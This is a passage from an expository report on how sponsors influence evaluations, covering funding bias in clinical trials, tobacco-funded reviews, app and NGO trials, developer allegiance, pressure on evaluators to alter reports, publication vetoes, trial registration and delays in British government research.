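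Several items on House's list did not seem to matter here. Dose, trial length, number of patients, age, sex, severity of illness and dropout rate together explained only about 4 percent of the effect, but this estimate is very uncertain and the data are compatible with anything up to 45 percent. Companies may also find it hard to predict which patients will respond to a psychiatric drug. In other fields, a sponsor may know better which doses and patients will give a good result.

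#### Funding and control

Research across many treatments shows a smaller and less consistent effect than Oostrom found. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight studies covering 2,725 trials. It compared trials within the same meta-analysis, so the treatments were similar. The overall ratio of odds ratios was 0.95, where a figure below 1 means that commercially funded trials found larger benefits, but the result was not significantly different from 1.

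The result depended on what the original studies had examined. Those that looked only at commercial funding gave a ratio of 1.06, which shows no sign of exaggeration. Those that looked at the risk that a commercial funder had influenced the trial gave a ratio of 0.88, which means that high-risk trials exaggerated benefits by an average of 12 percent. Nejstgaard and colleagues had planned this split in advance, which makes it more credible than a pattern found afterward, but they still call for confirmation.

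A larger project, *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, assembled data on 4,936 trials but has not yet settled the matter. Its preliminary ratio of 0.90 used only about a fifth of the data, and more than a third of all the trials did not report who had funded them. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found a ratio of 1.01 in cardiovascular trials, but companies had funded 88 percent of those trials, so there were few independent ones for comparison.

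If a funder's control over a study matters more than its money, readers need to know more than the funder's name. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomized trials, therefore also asks for the funder's exact role in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting. Its examples include a trial whose funders had no role in any of these and one in which the drug company Merck had a role in the design, the data and the writing.

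### Different conclusions from the same evidence

Review articles let researchers study interpretation by itself, because reviewers do not run trials or choose doses and can all draw on the same published research. In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 reviews on passive smoking from 1980 to 1995. Thirty-nine concluded that it was not harmful, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 29 of those.

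Two assessors judged the quality of each review without knowing who had written it or what Barnes and Bero expected to find. After adjusting for quality, peer review, topic and year, Barnes and Bero found that industry ties multiplied the odds of a "not harmful" conclusion by 88.4. None of the other factors made a significant difference.

The figure of 88.4 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, so it does not mean that such a conclusion was 88 times as likely. If 10 percent of independent reviews had called passive smoking harmless, their odds of doing so would be 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 88.4 gives a probability of about 91 percent. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5, but even the lowest figure is a very large difference.

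The study cannot show that money changed anyone's mind, because tobacco companies may have looked for scientists who already doubted the danger and paid them to write reviews. The reviews are equally misleading to readers in either case. A sponsor that keeps rehiring lenient evaluators creates the same problem.

Research on artificial sweeteners shows a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. In *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favorable results on weight, compared with one of the 23 reviews without industry sponsors. High risk of bias was common in both groups, so a quality check would not have distinguished the sponsored reviews from the others. Four sponsored reviews are too few to estimate the size of the difference.

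A study's conclusions can also be more favorable than its results justify. In animal research on statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, independent studies found larger benefits than sponsored ones. Yet 18 of 19 sponsored studies concluded in the drug's favor, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones, according to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*. The difference in conclusions was not quite statistically significant, but the Cochrane review found the same mismatch between results and conclusions in studies of drugs and devices.

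### Apps, workplace schemes and public health programs

Evaluations of health programs resemble evaluations of schools and aid projects more than drug trials do. People know whether they are using an app or attending a class, so blinding is difficult. Many outcomes are measured by questionnaire, and people who have spent weeks on a program may expect to feel better.

The evidence on sponsorship is thinner here, and for health apps it mostly shows that conflicts of interest are common. *Patient-Facing Mobile Apps to Treat High-Need, High-Cost Populations* covered 175 studies, and in 61 percent of them the authors or their employer had helped design or develop the app. Nearly half of the articles had no funding statement. *Cost-effectiveness of Digital Tools for Behavior Change Interventions* found potential conflicts in nine of 20 economic evaluations. These rates of conflict don't measure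 bias. A university team that builds and tests an app may have no money at stake, although it probably still hopes the app works.

*Efficacy and Conflicts of Interest in Randomized Controlled Trials* (O'Daffer, Colt and colleagues, 2022) found 14 randomized trials of Headspace and only one of Calm, both popular meditation apps. Seven of the Headspace trials reported a tie to the company, most often free access to the paid version for participants. That is a small favor compared with funding a drug trial, but in two trials Headspace employees helped design, run and analyze the study. Only five of the 14 Headspace trials had plans registered in advance.

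The choice of comparison mattered for these apps too. Six of the Headspace trials compared the app only with a waiting list, whose members got nothing until later. One of the larger trials, in 994 adults with signs of compulsive internet use, compared the app with both a waiting list and a muscle relaxation podcast. People who meditated had less anxiety and depression than the waiting list group, but no less than the muscle relaxation group. They did better than both groups on compulsive internet use. A company that wanted to advertise the app as a treatment for anxiety would have got a much better result by comparing it only with the waiting list.

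Oostrom calculated a sponsor effect for drugs, but the review by O'Daffer and colleagues does not provide one for apps. They did not pool the trials' effects because the outcomes varied too much. Calculating a sponsor effect would require several independent and sponsored trials of the same app, with the same comparison group.

Evidence on workplace wellness programs appears thinner still. One Headspace trial enrolled 238 employees of two British firms and compared the app with a waiting list. Employees who used the app reported better well-being and less job strain, but the improvement in their systolic blood pressure was only marginally significant. An employer that had bought the app and a skeptic could both describe the trial truthfully while emphasizing different outcomes. A single trial cannot show whether sponsorship affected the result.

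The sponsor of a public health scheme, such as a vaccination drive or anti-smoking campaign, is often a government whose stake is political rather than commercial. The tobacco and sweetener reviews cover health hazards, not programs to reduce them, so they are a poor guide to how such a sponsor affects an evaluation. The British survey of government-commissioned research and the delayed Troubled Families evaluation are closer comparisons, but neither provides an estimate that could be applied to a health campaign.

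## Working with the sponsor as a partner

When a government agency or a charity sponsors an evaluation, both sides often call the work a partnership. They say they share a goal, such as less crime or better health, and they agree on the design. Their staff may talk every day. The evaluator usually gets better access than an outsider would, but the sponsor can withdraw it.

In the 1990s, the criminologists Sherman and Strang worked with the police in Canberra as partners on four randomized trials of restorative justice conferences, at which offenders meet the people they have harmed. *Testing for Analysts' Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments* (Sherman and Strang, 2009) describes how they trained the whole police department in the trials' procedures. Sherman told officers that he was the independent evaluator, and he took no pay from the program. He also answered the phone at 2 a.m. when an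 officer called about the first eligible case. The trials depended on officers referring cases, so the police could have ended them without ever refusing to cooperate. When referrals fell, the two researchers proposed new ways to organize the conferences and tried to remind officers directly to keep referring, although police commanders preferred that they didn't.

Partnering with the sponsor can affect who agrees to take part, how well the program runs during the evaluation, and how the evaluator judges it. These effects need to be distinguished, as an example with invented figures shows.

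| Situation | Effect size (SD) |
|---|---|
| The average organization runs the program by itself | 0.10 |
| Organizations willing to be evaluated run it by themselves | 0.15 |
| The same organizations run it with the evaluator's help | 0.21 |
| The evaluator reports the result | 0.25 |

Biased judgment accounts for only the last 0.04 SD. But an average organization that adopts the program without help can expect an effect of 0.10 SD, less than half the reported figure, so a reader who looks only for dishonest reporting will miss most of the difference.

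### Who agrees to be evaluated

Organizations may volunteer for an evaluation for reasons related to how well their programs work. Allcott (2015) explains in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* that this can distort results in either direction. Managers who already know that a program works are more open to an outside test, and a randomized trial often needs a capable partner. But organizations that like to try new ideas may already run so many good programs that one more adds little.

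Measuring this bias requires many trials of the same program, and such sets of trials are rare. Allcott found one at Opower, which mailed American households reports that compared their electricity use with their neighbors' and suggested ways to save. By February 2013, 58 electric utilities had tested the reports in 111 randomized trials with 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten trials to predict the average effect in the next 101, adjusting in two ways for differences between the households.

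The two methods predicted that the later households would cut their electricity use by about 1.7 and 1.9 percent. They cut it by 1.26 percent, so the predictions were a third to a half too high. In a nationwide program, that error would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

Biased judgment is unlikely to explain the gap between the earlier and later results, because the outcome was electricity use and every trial was randomized. Opower's own analysts calculated the later results, using procedures they had agreed on with Allcott. If they had skewed those results in their company's favor, the gap would have been smaller.

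The early sites differed from the later ones. Utilities often started with the households that used the most electricity, which responded more strongly, and added others later. Richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the program, and their residents also saved more. For-profit utilities tended to wait for other utilities' results and then achieved smaller savings. These were all sensible business decisions, but they made the first ten trials a poor guide to the rest.

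Selection can also make a medical procedure look safer than it is. In the 1990s, two large trials found that surgery on a hardened neck artery was relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. The trials had admitted only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates. Later research cited by Allcott found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have done better with drugs.

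Organizations that partner in trials are often a small minority. For an evaluation of a US job training program, researchers approached 200 sites and only 16 agreed. Allcott found that about 2 percent of 1,903 microfinance institutions, which make small loans to poor people, had been partners in randomized trials. The partners were older and larger, had lower costs per borrower, and differed significantly from the rest on six of eight characteristics.

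#### An invitation that cites bad news

These figures do not show whether organizations avoid evaluations because they fear the result. Brigham, Findley and colleagues came closer to testing this by emailing 1,419 microfinance institutions, offering to collaborate on a randomized evaluation. Some emails summarized a study that found microcredit effective. Others summarized a study by the same researchers, with a very similar design, that found it ineffective. A control group's emails cited no studies.

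Blattman (2013), in *Do development organizations like to hear contrary findings*, reports that about 10 percent of the microfinance institutions that got the positive message responded, compared with about 5 percent of those that got the negative one. If the study's three groups were equal in size, about 47 institutions responded to the positive message and 24 to the negative one. Institutions that got the positive message were also significantly more likely to accept the invitation to consider an evaluation. Brigham and colleagues concluded that microfinance institutions have an "apparent aversion to learning".

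A reader who had led the microfinance support organization Freedom from Hunger for two decades disagreed in a comment on Blattman's post. The emails went out in late 2011, when managers were well aware of the bad press from three recent trials. A manager who received the negative email could reasonably expect unsympathetic researchers and a trial that was more trouble than it was worth. Another commenter noted that the negative email began with the sweeping statement that "academic research suggests that microfinance is ineffective." Managers who knew the research might have trusted the sender less after reading that.

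The experiment therefore shows that the message affects who responds, but not why. An institution's reply to an email is also not evidence of whether its program works. Still, an evaluator who needs partners has a reason to sound optimistic before collecting any data.

### How well the program runs

An organization that agrees to a trial may also get better results than others would with the same program. This matters a great deal in development economics, where nongovernmental organizations (NGOs) are common partners. NGOs ran almost 40 percent of the randomized trials in a set of top economics journals, according to Duke University's *NGOs and the effectiveness of interventions* (2023).

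Usmani, Jeuland and Pattanayak (2021), in *NGOs and the Effectiveness of Interventions*, estimated how much an NGO's local history contributes to an intervention's effectiveness. In the Indian state of Uttarakhand, they matched 19 villages where one NGO had been active with 19 similar villages where it had not. A trained team visited households in 70 hamlets, demonstrated two cleaner cookstoves and offered them at a discount, payable in installments.

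The World Bank's *The NGO boost to intervention effectiveness* explains that the research team made these visits itself but introduced itself as affiliated with the NGO. About 45 percent of households bought a stove in the villages where the NGO was new, compared with almost 60 percent where it had worked before. Both groups got the same kind of visit, so the higher sales probably came from trust the NGO had built earlier.

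The NGO had chosen where to work, and matching may not have removed every difference between the villages, so Usmani and colleagues also compared changes over time in hamlets with and without the stove offer. By this measure, the NGO's earlier work made households 16 percentage points more likely to own and use the new stoves at the first follow-up. The difference was no longer statistically significant at the final survey, perhaps because some stoves had broken.

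A trial with an NGO usually takes place where the NGO already works. Usmani and colleagues conclude that a typical NGO trial would have considerably overestimated what the stove campaign could achieve elsewhere.

In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations*, Vivalt (2020) compared programs across development research by who ran them. The collection contained 635 papers on 20 types of program, according to Collins in *Generalisability*. Programs run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or NGOs, even after Vivalt controlled for sample size.

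Governments may manage programs less closely or work in harder places. Academics who run a program may also judge it more kindly, so this gap could reflect some bias as well as better delivery. On a World Bank blog, Vivalt wrote that the pattern is worrying if small trials by academics or NGOs are meant to predict what a government would achieve on a larger scale.

### Developers who evaluate their own programs

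In crime prevention, program developers sometimes evaluate their own programs, which is about as close as a partnership can get. Researchers combined 300 randomized trials of programs meant to stop individuals from offending and found that evaluators with great influence over how the program was run reported consistently and substantially larger effects than other evaluators. The researchers also reviewed 50 earlier meta-analyses. Of the 12 that had tested whether the evaluator's involvement mattered, 11 found larger effects when the evaluator was involved, much like the developer effect in schools.

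In 2009, the criminologist Manuel Eisner examined two explanations for the better results found in evaluations that involve a program's developers. The cynical view is that developers bias the analysis in favor of their own programs. The high-fidelity view is that programs are more likely to be delivered correctly when their developers take part, so the better results are real. Eisner argued that the evidence could not rule out a substantial bias, and he proposed ways to look for it.

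Better delivery could plausibly account for a large gap. A review of more than 500 studies of prevention programs concluded that well-run programs had effects two to three times as large as poorly run ones.

Sherman and Strang thought Eisner's two explanations left out other possibilities. Developers may choose sites where they can tell the staff will do a good job. Independent evaluators may also be biased against a program, for example because they expect a negative finding to attract more attention.

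Their example is a 1970s experiment with police patrols in Kansas City. It covered only 15 patrol beats, so even large differences in robbery were not statistically significant. For almost two decades, many people took the result as evidence that extra patrols did not reduce crime. A later trial at 110 high-crime locations, which Sherman helped conduct, found that they did.

Sherman and Strang also gave a counterexample from 12 restorative justice trials. Independent evaluators analysed eight of them and found more benefit than the developers found in the other four. But the developers' four trials were all in Canberra, while seven of the other eight were in Britain, so the difference could be due to the place rather than the evaluator.

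A developer had also influenced the British analysis. Sherman, who had helped develop those seven trials, read a draft by the independent evaluator, Joanna Shapland. The draft measured whether offenders were reconvicted, and Sherman recommended also comparing how often they were reconvicted. Shapland added that analysis, which showed 27 percent fewer reconvictions across the seven trials. The overall pattern was statistically significant, though no single trial's result was. Sherman may well have been right about the measure, but because he recommended it, the result is weak evidence that evaluators reach favorable conclusions without a developer's influence.

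#### What would separate the two views

A good test would vary the developer's help and the evaluator's identity separately. Researchers could randomly choose which sites get the developer's help, then give the data from every site to both the developer and an outsider. Neither would see the other's analysis before finishing its own.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Sites with the developer's help do better in both analyses | The developer improves delivery |
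| The developer finds larger effects than the outsider in the same data | At least one of them is biased |
| Sites the developer picks do better than randomly chosen sites, with equal help | The developer selects favorable sites |

Several of these could be true at once. If the two analysts disagreed, an analysis plan fixed before anyone saw the data would help show which one had departed from it.

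The existing evidence is less direct. The Education Endowment Foundation's independently evaluated trials give the high-fidelity view some support, since effects were slightly larger under ideal conditions. Reconnecting Youth, an American program for teenagers at high risk of drug use, is evidence against it. Independent evaluators found that the program increased harmful behavior, and that the harm grew as delivery improved. Poor delivery therefore cannot explain why the developers had found better results. Biased analysis may not be the reason either, because the developers' original study was badly flawed, with far more people refusing to join the program group than the comparison group.

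*School‐based interventions for reducing disciplinary school exclusion*, a systematic review of programs to reduce suspensions and expulsions, found an average effect of 0.43 SD in 16 studies that tested a program under highly controlled conditions and 0.13 SD in 18 routine evaluations of established programs. The controlled studies may have had better delivery, more willing schools or more sympathetic evaluators, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations. An updated version, *School‐Based Interventions for Reducing Disciplinary School Exclusion*, found the smallest effect in studies by independent evaluators, at 0.055 SD, which was not statistically significant.

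The link between conflicts of interest and larger reported effects is not clear in every field. *Effectiveness of a universal health-promoting parenting program* reports that Eisner and Humphreys found larger effects for early family and parenting programs when a conflict of interest was likely, but the difference was not significant.

Comparisons of developer-led and independent trials depend on knowing who did what. Sherman and Strang say that almost none of the details of their changing roles had appeared in any written report, so a reviewer would have had to guess which label fit their Canberra trials.

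### Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy

Psychotherapy researchers call an evaluator's preference for one treatment "researcher allegiance." *Effects of emotionally oriented parental interventions* reports that earlier studies found it had medium to large effects on results. The same review cites work by Dragioti and colleagues on randomized trials of psychotherapy, which found a stronger allegiance effect when the developer of the preferred treatment was an author and had trained or supervised the therapists.

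Better training could again explain part of that result, but the training may be better on only one side of the comparison. The recent meta-analysis *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* looks at trials that compare humanistic therapies with other kinds. Many of the trials showed allegiance against the humanistic therapy, and in many the humanistic treatment was not "bona fide", a term for a complete therapy that trained therapists deliver with the intention of helping the patient.

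Comparing a full version of one therapy with a reduced version of another is like testing a drug against too low a dose of its rival, although a therapist who believes in one approach may create the imbalance unintentionally. The meta-analysis also cites an earlier review of depression treatments, which found that, after controlling for allegiance, nondirective supportive therapy, a type of humanistic therapy, was as effective as other psychological treatments.

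The meta-analysis treats allegiance as a human tendency to believe in one's own ideas rather than a deliberate attempt to skew results. Researchers who know about this tendency may be able to reduce its effect. They can also run an allegiance-controlled trial, in which each therapy's supporters plan and supervise their own side. In a program evaluation, the people who run the comparison program would have as much say over its delivery as the sponsor has over the program under test.

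### The case for partnership

Many evaluations would be impossible or much more expensive without a partner. Usmani and colleagues point out that NGOs give researchers local knowledge, staff and access to the people a program is meant to serve. In Canberra, regular contact with the police probably helped keep cases coming into the trials. An evaluator who refused to talk to officers might have been more independent but might also have had too few cases to learn anything.

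Partners can also make an evaluation's questions more relevant. The former head of Freedom from Hunger complained that researchers usually control the questions, and that practitioners often want to know why something happened, not only whether it worked. A trial that finds no effect may give a manager little idea what to change. Freedom from Hunger had worked with academics on randomized trials as part of a learning program that often led it to change its views. One practitioner's account of a single organization is weak evidence that partnerships generally increase the use of findings.

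No study appears to separate the effect of the word "partnership" from the effect of the working arrangement. In the microfinance experiment, every institution received a partnership offer, and only the research cited in the email varied. Usmani and colleagues compared villages with different histories, while the crime prevention research compared evaluators with different roles.

Researchers could test directly, and fairly cheaply, whether calling the sponsor a partner affects evaluators' judgment. They could give evaluators the same fee, access and data, but describe the sponsor to half of them as a partner and to the other half as the organization under review. If the first group gave higher ratings, the description alone would have affected their judgment. A second version could keep the description the same and vary daily contact, to learn how contact might affect evaluators embedded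 in AI companies.

Commissioners can separate the roles without waiting for that experiment. One team can work with the partner on the questions, recruitment and delivery, while a second team that has never met the program's staff analyses the data under a plan fixed in advance. The second team would still have data only from sites that agreed to take part, so the report should state how many organizations were invited and how many refused.

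## Reviewing drafts and publishing results

A sponsor's staff know the program well and often catch mistakes in an evaluator's draft, such as misstating a budget figure or overlooking that a site closed halfway through the study. They can properly correct facts, question whether the data support a conclusion, and ask for a clearer explanation. *How to Manage Pressure to Change Reports* (2019) argues that evaluators should be as open to criticism as anyone else, but that clients must not ask them to distort their findings.

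Requests to change wording are harder to judge. Suppose a job-training program raised employment by an estimated 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of 5 points, and the draft says it "failed to help people find work". The sponsor asks for "had no clear effect on employment" instead. The evaluator should accept this change even though it favors the program, because it is more accurate. The study cannot rule out a gain of 7 points. If the sponsor asked for "produced promising gains in employment", the evaluator should refuse, because the data are also compatible with a loss of 3 points.

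### Four kinds of influence

Pleger and Sager (2018), in *Betterment, undermining, support and distortion*, developed a model for distinguishing proper from improper influence. It sorts influence into four types by whether it is constructive or destructive and whether it is direct or indirect. The comments in this table are invented and refer to the job-training program.

| Type | Kind of influence | Sample comment from the sponsor |
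|---|---|---|
| Betterment | Constructive and direct | "The draft counts 412 participants, but our records show 421. Please check." |
| Support | Constructive and indirect | "Here are the attendance records for every site, including the two that closed. Our data manager can answer questions." |
| Undermining | Destructive and indirect | "We still have concerns about the tone. Please revise the chapter again before we arrange sign-off." |
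| Distortion | Destructive and direct | "Delete the result on earnings and say that the program helped people find work." |

The model includes three questions for an evaluator who is unsure about a request: whether the person knows that they are exerting influence, whether the change would make the evaluation worse, and whether it would violate scientific standards. The influence is more destructive the more often the answer is yes, and the last question counts most.

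The question about awareness is the least useful, because a sponsor who corrects a wrong number also knows what they are doing, and an evaluator can only guess at motives. But the evaluator can check a proposed change against the data. Deleting the earnings result would mislead readers even if the sponsor sincerely thought it unimportant. When a comment is vague, like the one about tone, the evaluator can ask the sponsor which sentence is wrong and what evidence shows it.

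### How often sponsors press for changes

*Program Evaluators and Ethical Challenges* (Morris and Cohn, 1993) surveyed members of the American Evaluation Association, who mentioned problems with reporting findings far more often than any other ethical difficulty.

Two decades later, *You Want Me to Do WHAT?* (Morris and Clark, 2013) described an anonymous survey of more than 2,500 randomly chosen members of the same association. Thirty-seven percent responded, or 940 people according to Morris's 2009 conference paper of the same title. Forty-two percent of respondents said that someone with a stake in an evaluation had pressed them to misrepresent findings, and 70 percent of this group had faced such pressure more than once. The aim was usually to make results look better than the evaluator thought they were. In nearly 40 percent of these episodes, the evaluator believed the stakeholder knew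 they were asking for misrepresentation.

Evaluators who had a bad experience may have been more likely to reply. If none of the evaluators who ignored the survey had ever come under pressure, the figure for the whole sample would be about 16 percent instead of 42. If all of them had, it would be about 79 percent.

Surveys in other countries also found widespread pressure. *Are Some Countries More Prone to Pressure Evaluators than Others?* (2017) compared results from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Switzerland. In all four countries, the person who commissioned the evaluation was the main source of pressure. *Don't tell me cause it hurts* (Pleger and Sager, 2016) describes the Swiss survey, in which about half of the evaluators had experienced pressure, and 90 percent of those had experienced it more than once. Pressure was more common in evaluations that judged a program's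 results than in those meant to improve the program while it was running, as we would expect if sponsors push harder when more is at stake.

These surveys cannot be used to rank the countries. Social Science Space's *Prone to Pressure* (2016), a summary of the comparison, reports repeated pressure for 49 percent of German evaluators, but does not make clear whether this is a share of all respondents or only of those who had come under pressure. "Pressure" can also mean anything from a request for softer wording to a demand for a false result.

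#### Requests to British academics

The LSE GV314 Group asked the academics in its survey whether officials had requested changes to the draft that would affect the interpretation of the findings or the weight given to them. Forty-six percent had received no such request, 33 percent had received one or two, and 19 percent had received more.

Some requests were plainly improper. One official demanded a set of figures, against the researcher's advice, because he thought they would make the program look better. When they did not, he wanted them removed. The researcher refused, but department staff kept emailing and calling four or five times a day, and the figures were eventually removed from the executive summary. In UN reports, the summary was also the part that differed most depending on who had commissioned the report.

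Several academics said that the department's research managers cared about sound research and sometimes protected them from the officials responsible for the policy. The LSE GV314 Group thinks pressure would probably be much stronger without these managers. This view fits the Australian experience, in which consultants marked down projects while working for a unit that wanted credible ratings.

#### What clients admit to

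For *Don't you forget about me*, Schmidli, Pleger and Hadorn (2022) emailed a survey to more than 55,000 people in the United States who might commission evaluations. They got only 62 usable replies, many with questions skipped, so the results show what some clients do but not how common it is.

Of the 27 clients who answered questions about specific requests, 17 had asked an evaluator to rephrase a judgment, eight to leave out parts of a report, and seven to make the presentation more positive. Schmidli and colleagues count all these requests as destructive influence, although they acknowledge that such requests can also correct errors. By that count, 22 of 26 clients had exerted destructive influence at least once. All the clients who answered the relevant questions had also exerted constructive influence, such as sending information early or discussing how to improve the evaluation.

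Of 18 clients who described how they had reacted to an unsatisfactory evaluation, four had told the evaluator not to expect future work, three had said they might withdraw the contract, and one had threatened not to publish the report. Yet none of the 32 clients who answered another question recalled an evaluator accusing them of applying pressure. Schmidli and colleagues suggest that evaluators keep quiet because they fear losing contracts.

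### What evaluators do under pressure

Most evaluators seem to compromise when sponsors ask for changes. Among the 89 British academics whom officials had asked for substantial changes, 74 percent reached a compromise, 20 percent made the requested changes and 5 percent made none. Similarly, 21 of 30 American clients said their requests usually ended in a compromise. But a compromise can be as minor as changing an adjective or as serious as dropping a result from the summary. Many of the academics said they accepted cosmetic changes but resisted substantive ones.

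In Morris and Clark's survey, evaluators thought the pressure had led to misrepresentation in 16 percent of episodes. They were least satisfied when someone had changed a report without their consent. Just under a third of those who had faced pressure thought something could have prevented it.

That 16 percent is a share of episodes of pressure, not of reports. Suppose 100 evaluators each write 20 reports, and 42 of them come under pressure three times each. If 16 percent of those 126 episodes lead to misrepresentation, about 20 of the 2,000 reports, or 1 percent, will misrepresent something. If the 42 evaluators come under pressure ten times each, the share will be more than 3 percent. To tell which figure is closer to the truth, we would need to know how many reports the evaluators wrote and how often they came under pressure.

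Those numbers would still come from evaluators' own accounts, and compliant evaluators may soften a draft before anyone pressures them. One American client complained that an evaluator had "muted" findings in the written report after presenting them more frankly in person.

The tone of a finished report does not show whether officials softened it. Of 13 British academics who simply made the requested changes, two (15 percent) produced a positive report, compared with 46 percent of the 80 who received no requests. Officials may have requested changes mainly when a draft was critical, and a report could have become much softer and still counted as critical. To find out, researchers would need to compare first drafts with published versions.

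The LSE survey found a much clearer pattern at an earlier stage, the choice of research questions. When academics chose the questions, 23 percent of 43 reports supported the policy. When the government chose them, 50 percent of 80 did, and when the two sides chose them together, 57 percent of 44 did. Departments may let academics choose the questions more often for some kinds of policy than others, so the difference isn't necessarily caused by influence. But it suggests that a commissioner may leave a draft alone because the choice of questions has already made unfavorable findings less likely.

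### Contracts that give the sponsor a veto

A sponsor that cannot change a report may still be able to stop its publication. Education companies can withhold studies they carry out themselves, and a contract can give a sponsor the same power over an outside evaluator's work.

*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined the plans for 647 clinical trials with company involvement, which ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these plans, 456 mentioned an agreement on publication. In 393 of the 456, or 86 percent, the company had the right to reject a paper or at least review it. Only 39 put no restrictions on the researchers, and the other 24 referred to separate documents.

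Kasenda and colleagues' figure of 86 percent combines the right to reject a draft with the right to review it, because the wording was often ambiguous. It is therefore not the share of companies with a veto. A right to reject lets a company prevent publication, while a right to review may do no harm if it ends after a month. A smaller Danish study they cite examined 88 trial plans and found that companies could have prevented publication in half of the trials.

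These figures show the power companies had, but not whether they used it. By April 2013, researchers had published 240 of the 393 restricted trials (61 percent) and 28 of the 39 unrestricted ones (72 percent). The lower rate for restricted trials is what we would expect if companies used their power, but with only 39 unrestricted trials, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Readers often cannot find out about clauses that restrict publication. Of 268 published trials with a known agreement, 197 had journal articles that did not mention it. Another 25 articles suggested that the researchers had been free to publish, but the trial plans for 18 of them contained a restriction. An evaluator who says that the sponsor did not interfere should therefore publish the clause. Publication terms matter in the same way when AI developers such as OpenAI let outsiders test their models.

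### Registering a study before the result is known

A public register can make it harder to hide a study or to change its main outcome after the results are known. Researchers record in it what they plan to measure, and readers can compare that plan with the report.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. None of the trials published before 2000 had been entered in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, but all of the later ones had.

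| Result on the main outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

The share of trials that found a significant benefit on their main outcome fell from 57 percent to 8 percent. Registration could explain much of this drop, because it forced researchers to name their main outcome in advance. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If researchers had been free to present that outcome as the main one, almost half of the later trials could have looked successful.

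Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Harder comparisons do not seem to be the reason, because about 60 percent of the trials used a placebo in both periods. A decline in company sponsorship is also an unlikely explanation, since 23 of the 25 later trials had company money or free drugs. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The NHLBI was also directly involved in running nearly 80 percent of the later trials, whereas researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. A stricter funder might have reduced the number of favorable results even without a registry.

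The later trials also measured different outcomes. By a rough count from the outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used a surrogate such as artery width, which is often easier to improve than illness or death, compared with four of the 25 later trials. But the share of trials that found a benefit also fell among those that measured illness or death, from seven of 14 earlier trials to one of 21 later ones.

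Timing is a bigger problem for the case for registration. The NHLBI had begun funding 18 of the 25 later trials before 2000, so researchers may have registered some of them well after they began. Kaplan and Irvin say that their data cannot show that registration caused the change. Oostrom found that the sponsor effect in psychiatric drug trials shrank after journals began to require registration, which also suggests that registration had an effect, but this too is a comparison over time.

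### Delays in government research

Governments often say they will publish the research they pay for, but they can still delay publication until a convenient moment. In 2015 the charity Sense about Science began an inquiry into such delays in Britain, led by Stephen Sedley, a retired appeal judge and a trustee of the charity.

*Missing Evidence* (Sedley, 2016) found no recent evidence that departments had suppressed outside research indefinitely, but good evidence that they had delayed it, though nobody could say how often. The inquiry asked 24 departments and two agencies what research they had commissioned over two years. Four departments and both agencies provided complete lists, while ten departments said that finding out would cost too much. Sedley therefore relied on nine known cases, most of which had become public because someone complained to the press.

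In one case, a trial scheme let patients register with a family doctor outside their own area. The Department of Health asked the evaluators for an interim report before they had finished analysing the data, so that it could use the findings in contract talks with doctors. The final report appeared in the same week as a new contract that extended the choice to patients nationwide. The report showed that only 43 of 345 eligible practices had taken part, and that 15 of those had registered no patients from outside their area. Sedley could not establish whether slow peer review, revisions, pressure from ministers or simple inertia had delayed the final report.

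In another case, the environment department took eight months to publish a review of why more people were using food banks. Meanwhile, a minister argued that use had risen because there were more food banks. The unpublished review pointed instead to sudden financial crises, often related to changes in welfare benefits. The department blamed the delay on quality checks, but the researchers said the initial peer review had been positive. Their contract let the department prevent publication without giving a reason.

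In *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy*, Rutter read Sedley's findings mainly as evidence of disorganization. That is probably right for many departments, since officials who cannot list their own studies are unlikely to be carefully planning to hide them. But poor records also make it easy to hold back an awkward report, because few people know it exists.

#### Could stricter rules reduce research?

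Jonathan Portes, then at the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, warned the inquiry that most ministers would commission much less independent research if they knew that every report had to be published on a fixed date. He wanted each major department to have an independent evaluation office with a protected budget, much like the arrangement Picciotto recommends.

Sedley replied that departments with public research registers were among those that commissioned the most research. This is reassuring but does not answer Portes, because a department that commissions a lot of research has more need for a register. A better test would compare how much each department commissioned before and after it adopted a register.

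#### The British Evaluation Registry

Sedley recommended a single public register of all research that the British government commissions from outsiders. A government spokesman replied in Parliament that departments could already publish research in one place, on the government's website (Hansard, 2017). The website would help readers find published reports, but they would not be able to see from it that a report was missing.

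A parliamentary committee called for a public tracker of evaluations in 2022. Markson's *Public site for government evaluations delayed due to resourcing issues* (2024) reported that limited resources had delayed the public version. Civil Service's *Public Launch of the Evaluation Registry* (2025) announced the registry's opening in March 2025. By June it had more than 1,750 entries, according to OSR's *Welcoming the new Evaluation Registry* (2025).

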